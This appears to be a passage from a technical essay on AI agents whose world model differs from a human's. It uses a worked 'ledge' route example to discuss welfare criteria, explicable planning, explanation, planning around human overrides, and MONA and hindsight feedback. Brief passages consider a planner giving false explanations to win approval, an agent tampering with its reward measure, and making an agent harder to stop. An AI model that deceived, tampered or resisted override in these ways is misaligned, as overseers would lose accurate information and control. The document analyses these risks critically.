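Suppose the human believes a spirit lives on the ledge and assigns a penalty of 100 to disturbing it. No state in the agent's model corresponds to a disturbed spirit, so the agent could conclude that the penalty never applies and take the ledge. But she may have learned about the spirit from people who used it to explain why travellers fell, in which case the penalty stands for a real danger. Or she may revere the place and would still do so if she stopped believing in the spirit. Asking what she would want if informed doesn't settle this, since her answer might depend on how the truth was explained to her.

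*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (Jozdien, 2024) describes a similar problem. Someone is trying to help an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks if animals have souls. Answering "no" might be true but still mislead him about what he cares about. The helper could instead explain that souls aren't really what matters to him and talk about welfare and moral status, if the altruist is willing to listen.

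Wentworth doesn't think all values are like this. A tree is a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien with a very different model could recognise it. The fallen state on the ledge is equally easy to identify in both models. The argument for π* is safest for values about things that can be identified in both models, and the agent has to know which of her values these are before it relies on its own model.

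### Policies that are better whoever is right

Economists face a related question when people hold different beliefs and an outsider has to judge what is good for them. They usually start from the Pareto principle, by which a change that everyone prefers is an improvement. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), Philippe Mongin argues that such agreement can be spurious, because people may agree on a choice while disagreeing about both the facts and their goals.

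The ledge can produce such a case. Suppose an agent is carrying a parcel with two owners. The first wants it delivered, has the usual reward and believes p is 0.01, so she prefers the ledge. The second pays 10 for insurance that pays him 100 if the agent falls, and he believes p is 0.20, so he also prefers the ledge. The ledge benefits her only if p is below 0.06 and him only if p is above 0.10, so no value of p makes it good for both. If p is really 0.08, taking the ledge leaves each of them 2 worse off. Their agreement therefore gives the agent no reason to think the ledge is a good choice.

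Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a test that doesn't require the outsider to know whose beliefs are right. They treat every weighted average of the people's beliefs as reasonable and call one arrangement worse than another only if it is worse under every such average. In their example, two friends want to bet on what a pillow is stuffed with, but they have to cut it open to find out. Each expects to profit, but whatever is inside, one friend's winnings are the other's losses, so together they lose the price of the pillow.

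An agent and a human can use the same test. If she believes p is 0.20 and the agent believes it is 0.01, the reasonable values lie between these numbers, on both sides of 0.06, so the test doesn't favour either route. But suppose there is also a safe route of 8 steps, worth −8, that she hasn't considered. It beats her choice, worth −10, under every reasonable belief, so the agent can take it without claiming to know more about the ledge than she does. If the agent is right about p, the 8-step route is worth 3 less than the ledge but still 2 more than the route she would have chosen.

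Because the criterion leaves many choices open instead of deciding who is right, something else, such as the human's instructions, has to determine what the agent does. The criterion also depends on which beliefs count as reasonable. If she thinks the 8-step route has a 5% chance of a fall, she values it at −13 and it no longer passes. If she and the agent are both wrong in the same direction, the true value of p may lie outside the range of beliefs considered, and a policy that passes can still leave her worse off.

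## Expected behaviour, explanation and feedback after the outcome

An agent that knows the ledge is safe has options besides obeying a mistaken human or overruling her. It can behave more as she expects, correct her beliefs, plan around her reactions, or let her judge its choices after she has seen their outcomes.

### Paying to avoid surprise

Explicable behaviour is behaviour close to what the human expects, given her beliefs about the dynamics. An agent that aims for it moves towards π_H and gives up some of the value of π*. In return, it avoids confusing her or losing her trust. Suppose surprising her carries a penalty of c. When the true chance of a fall is 0.01 and she believes it is 0.20, the ledge is worth −5 − c and the long route −10, so the agent takes the long route if c is above 5.

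Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, measure surprise by comparing the trips the agent makes with the trips the human expects. Their agent maximises

expected return − λ × KL(agent's trips, expected trips)

The first distribution comes from the agent's policy under T, and the second from the policy the human expects under T_H. The KL divergence between them is 0 when they match, and λ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

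If the human were certain that the agent would take the long route, the divergence for the ledge would be infinite, and no gain could justify surprising her. Gong and Zhang avoid this by assuming that her expectations are noisy. If she expects the agent to take the ledge one time in ten, the best policy is to choose between the routes at random. The agent takes the ledge on 93% of trips when λ is 1, on half of them when λ is 2.1, and on about 20% when λ is 5. The share stays above 8% however high λ is, because an agent that never took the ledge would also go against her expectations.

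To learn what people expect, Gong and Zhang show them pairs of clips and ask which behaviour is more expected. They fit a surrogate reward to the answers, which should equal

u_H = log T_H(s′|s, a) + log π_H(a|s)

The agent needs only this sum, so it doesn't have to separate the human's beliefs from her goals. However, the paper defines u_H as a function of only the state and action, and the first term also depends on the next state. On the last step of the ledge, u_H as defined gives a safe crossing and a fall the same score, even though the human thinks the crossing is four times as likely. Letting u_H depend on the next state would fix this.

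Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks with a reward of 100 at the goal. In the first two, the human overestimated the agent's chance of falling into a pit when it was near one. In the other two, she thought ice was slippery and sand was easy to cross. In fact, the agent handled ice well, but sand trapped it in the third task and slowed it in the fourth. The table gives the average return.

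| Task | Explicable policy search | Trained on reward only | Trained on human expectations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pit | 95.53 | 97.46 | 74.51 |
| 2: pit | 94.07 | 95.65 | 23.28 |
| 3: sand traps the agent | 96.80 | 94.47 | −50.76 |
| 4: sand is slow | 92.37 | 93.27 | 26.52 |

In the pit tasks, the explicable agent made a detour that reduced its reward by less than 2. It avoided the sand in the third task, against the human's expectation, and crossed it in the fourth. The explicable agent earned more than the reward-only agent in the third task, so the reward-only agent can't have found the optimal policy there, and these differences are only rough estimates of value loss. Gong and Zhang blame the poor results in the last column mainly on the difficulty of learning a task with rare rewards from comparisons of clips.

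They also report that their method had the highest explicability score in every task. The printed scores go up to 94.87, although a negative KL divergence can't be above 0. Each printed score is at most 5 below the corresponding return, so the scores probably include the return. If so, subtracting it leaves explicable policy search ahead in only the first two tasks.

In a simulated driving study, 12 of 14 valid participants expected a car to brake effectively on a sleety day, but the road was too slippery for that. When the car in front slowed down, an agent trained on reward alone changed lanes at once, while one trained on people's expectations braked and came dangerously close. The explicable agent braked first and then changed lanes. A new group of 11 people gave the explicable agent an average rating of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for the reward-only agent and 5.9 for the one that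 only braked (p = 0.037 for a difference among the three).

The statistical test treated the 33 ratings as independent, although each person rated all three agents. The ratings also measure approval by people who probably shared the false belief about braking, so they don't show that the explicable agent drove most safely.

### Limiting the loss

It is hard to choose λ, because it converts a divergence into units of reward and nobody knows the exchange rate. Gong and Zhang adjusted it by hand. If λ is too high, an agent may do something dangerous because people expect it. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, set a limit instead. Their agent picks the policy with the highest value in the human's model, as long as its true value is high enough:

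maximise V_{T_H}(π) subject to V_T(π) ≥ δ × V_T(π*)

The designer chooses a δ above 0 and at most 1. The condition must hold from every state, so the agent can't start well and later end up in danger by doing what the human expects.

A limit set as a fraction of the optimal value doesn't work when returns are negative. With δ = 0.9, the limit in the route example is −4.5, which even the optimal policy can't reach. Adding a reward of 100 at the end of every trip, whether or not the agent falls, changes no decision, but it raises the value of the optimal policy to 95 and that of the long route to 90, so the long route passes. With an added reward of 20, the values are 15 and 10, and the long route fails.

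A limit on the loss itself, V_T(π*) − V_T(π) ≤ d, avoids both problems. If d is 5 or more, the agent takes the long route. Suppose d is 4, and there is also the safe 8-step route, which the human wrongly thinks has a 5% chance of a fall. She values it at −13, which is worse than the long route but better than the ledge at −24. Its true value is −8, a loss of 3, so the agent takes it. The limit also protects her when she is too optimistic. If the true chance of a fall on the ledge is 20% and she believes it is 1%, taking the ledge would lose 14, so the agent does not take it.

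In Hanni and colleagues' simulated cliff worlds, the human wrongly believed the agent could slip off the edge. The agent kept some distance from it, but less than the human expected. In a test with a real robot, the human expected it to put a napkin beside her plate, not realising that a vase restricted its arm. The optimal plan was to leave the napkin farther away. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove round the table to reach the plate, and with δ at 0.80 it moved the vase first.

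This method requires the agent to know both models and to search through many policies. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) extend it to agents that learn in continuous environments, with limits on both safety costs and lost return. They tested the extension in simulations and on a physical robot, but they took the surrogate reward as given, so their results don't show how well the limits work with expectations learned from real people. In all these methods, the agent measures the loss with its own model. If that model is wrong about the ledge, the limit may permit a dangerous route.

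### Correcting the human's model

The agent can also keep its plan and explain it. If the explanation works, the human's preferred policy moves towards π*, and the explanation takes only her time and attention. In the ledge example, avoiding the long route saves the equivalent of 5 steps per trip, so six trips make up for an explanation that takes her the equivalent of 30 steps.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a search through models. The agent has a plan that is optimal in its own model but not in the human's. It looks for the smallest set of corrections to the human's model that makes the plan optimal there too. Each correction must bring the human's model closer to the agent's.

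Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. A user who doesn't know this can't see why its plan includes tucking the arm. Telling her that the robot can't move until the arm is tucked is enough to justify the plan. But if she later learns that the torso must be low as well, the plan looks wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso and so expects a separate crouch. A longer explanation is that moving requires a low torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then stays optimal in her model whatever else she learns about how her model differs from the robot's.

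Chakraborti and colleagues created mistaken human models by deleting parts of standard planning problems. In Blocksworld, where the human's model differed from the original in 10 ways, the shortest explanations had 2 or 3 corrections, and explanations that stay valid as the human learns more had 3 to 5. In a logistics domain with 5 differences, both kinds needed 4 or 5 corrections. Finding an explanation for one Blocksworld problem took 18 seconds with 3 differences and almost two hours with 10.

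To match the agent's model exactly, the human would have to change her estimate of the chance of a fall on the ledge from 0.20 to 0.01. But she would prefer the ledge route at any estimate below 0.06, so the agent could just tell her that the chance is less than one in twenty.

She also has to believe the explanation. If she takes a weighted average of her own estimate and the agent's, the result is below 0.06 only if she gives the agent's figure more than 74% of the weight. If she gives it less, the explanation improves her estimate but doesn't change her choice.

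A record of past crossings may persuade her more easily. If she holds her estimate of 0.20 about as firmly as someone who has seen five crossings, one of which ended in a fall, 12 further crossings without a fall lower it to 1/17, just under 0.06. If she holds it as firmly as someone who has seen 10 falls in 50 crossings, it takes 117 further crossings without a fall to bring her estimate below 0.06.

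An agent could also persuade her with a lie. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could give explanations it knows to be false if its corrections did not have to match its own model. If the true chance of a fall were 0.20, it could get her to approve the ledge by telling her the chance was 0.01. Requiring corrections to match the model prevents such lies, but an agent that wrongly believes the ledge is safe will still pass on its error, and she will then no longer object to the plan.

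### How people use explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the study, a robot searches a building after a disaster, and a commander outside has a map that may be out of date.

In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot and explained its routes by correcting the commander's map. The 12 who only had to show that the routes were correct and optimal mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the shortest that would work.

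In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation usually judged the route correctly. Participants requested one much less often when the route was optimal on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time.

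| Robot's plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with an explanation | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise, with a shorter explanation | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the commander expects | none | 16 |

Matching the commander's expectations nearly tripled the plan's cost. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* covers compromises like the one in the middle row, where the robot explains part of the difference and adapts its behaviour to the rest. In the route example, the agent might persuade the human that the 8-step route is safe and avoid the ledge for now.

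These participants knew their maps might be out of date and had little reason to doubt the robot. The study therefore shows that people can use corrections they accept, but not that a correction will change a firmly held belief. The wording may matter too. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several shortest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

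### Planning around the human's reactions

Sometimes the agent can't change the human's beliefs but has to share control with her. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a helper and a human who share the same reward, where the helper has the correct dynamics and the human has the wrong ones. The helper commits to a policy, and the human responds with whatever is best according to T_H. The helper therefore looks for the policy with the highest true value given her response. Neither side's beliefs change, and the resulting behaviour can differ from both π* and π_H.

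Suppose the human can override the agent at the start and send it the long way, with a penalty of 4 for doing so. She estimates that an override is worth −14, so she overrides whenever she expects the agent's route to be worth less than −14. As before, the true chance of a fall on the ledge is 0.01, but she believes it is 0.20, and she believes the chance of a fall on the 8-step route is 0.05.

| Helper's choice | What she thinks it is worth | Her response | True result |
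|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | −24 | overrides | −14 |
| Long route | −10 | allows it | −10 |
| 8-step route | −13 | allows it | −8 |

A helper that assumes the human shares its model sets off along the ledge and ends up with −14. It would have done better to adopt her mistaken model and take the long route from the start. A helper that knows her beliefs takes the 8-step route. If she must decide whether to override before seeing which way the helper will go, it can do slightly better by taking the ledge one time in eleven and the 8-step route otherwise. She then values this policy at exactly −14 and has no reason to override, while its true value is about −7.7.

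Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In one, a driver overestimated the risk of accidents in the fast lanes of a motorway. Helpers that knew the driver's model did considerably better than one that assumed the driver's model was correct, and randomised policies did slightly better than deterministic ones. When the penalty for overriding was small, the helper that assumed the driver's model was correct did worse than one that acted on the driver's mistaken model, because the driver kept overriding it and incurring the penalty. A second simulation, about finding food and repairing a shelter, gave similar results.

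They also prove a limit on how much value is lost, relative to the best joint policy, when a helper assumes that the human's model is correct. The limit has the same form as the one in the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.95, as in the simulations, it is too loose to exclude any possible loss for a mistake as large as the one on the ledge. Finding the best policy to commit to is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

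The results came closer to the joint optimum as the penalty for overriding increased. On the ledge, if the penalty were more than 14, the human would let the agent take the short route and gain 5. But these scores assume that the agent has the correct model, so they are not enough to conclude that it should be harder to stop. If the true chance of a fall is 0.20 but the agent believes it is 0.01, the same penalty leaves the human with −24 instead of −10.

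### Approval before and after the outcome

The feedback people give when training an agent depends on what they know at the time. A person can judge an action by the outcome she expects, or wait until she has seen the actual outcome.

*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses approval based on foresight. The agent learns to choose each action only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of the action's long-term effects. All planning beyond the current step therefore comes from the overseer. This is meant to stop the agent from learning multi-step schemes that earn a high reward in ways she didn't intend.

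If the overseer believes the chance of a fall is 0.20, the agent follows π_H and takes the long route, as it does when it learns from her cumulative advantages. Even a thousand safe crossings wouldn't change this unless they changed her estimate, because later rewards don't affect what the agent learns to do at the junction. An agent trained on the reward for whole trips would discover that the ledge is better, but it could also discover how to tamper with whatever measures the reward. Foresight approval prevents both discoveries if she would approve of neither action.

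In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues propose "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", in which people judge an AI system's advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen if someone followed it. They compared this with standard training on immediate feedback in three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. Hindsight feedback made the advice significantly more useful to people, who also remained highly satisfied with it. The researchers found some evidence that the benefit carried over to other tasks.

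Hindsight moves the learned policy towards π* if the simulation uses the true dynamics. If the simulation's designer shares the human's mistaken belief that the chance of a fall is 0.20, the simulation only confirms her mistake. If the simulation puts the chance at 0.01 when the true chance is 0.20, the agent learns to take the ledge, at a loss of 14. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, where causes and effects interact over a long time.

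Even a perfect simulation can mislead if people see only one outcome. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.20, so the long route is better. Four simulations in five show a safe 4-step trip along the ledge, which people prefer to the 10-step long route. If the agent learns only how often people approve each route, it will choose the ledge, because approval rates don't reflect how bad a fall is. Average ratings would solve this if people rated each trip by its total reward, since the ledge would then average −24. People could also see many simulated trips at once before choosing. Neither remedy helps with someone who judges decisions by cumulative advantage, because she rates the ledge lower even after a safe crossing.

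### Beliefs that block their own correction

A cautious person may never see the outcome that would correct her. If she overestimates the chance of a fall at 0.20, she sends the agent the long way, and it arrives safely every time. She learns nothing about the ledge from those trips, so her estimate stays at 0.20. An optimist who believes the chance is 0.01 when it is 0.20 sends the agent along the ledge, at an average loss of 14 per trip, and sees it fall on about one trip in five. Experience therefore tends to correct people who underestimate a danger but not those who overestimate it.

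Several of the methods above can keep a pessimist in this position. An agent that behaves as she expects, or that she trains by foresight approval, stays off the ledge. A helper that plans around her overrides avoids the routes where she would stop it. Gong and Zhang assume that watching the agent doesn't easily change the human's beliefs, which they think is reasonable for deep-seated biases but not when she merely lacks information. In that case, an agent that always did what she expected would deprive her of the evidence she needs.

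Explanations and simulations can change her estimate without a real crossing, but only if she trusts them. If she doesn't, the agent could propose a real trial with less at stake. Suppose a net under the ledge reduces the penalty for a fall from 100 to 10. The short route is then worth −6 even at her estimate of 0.20, so she will choose it over the long route herself. If she is only as confident in her estimate as someone who has seen one fall in five crossings, she will take the ledge without the net after 12 safe crossings with it.

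The trial can also mislead her. If the true chance of a fall is 0.20, there is about a 7% chance of 12 safe crossings in a row. She would then remove the net and lose 14 on each trip until further falls changed her mind. The trial can also be misleading if the net changes the chance of a fall. If the agent walks more steadily because the net is there, the bare ledge will look safer than it is.
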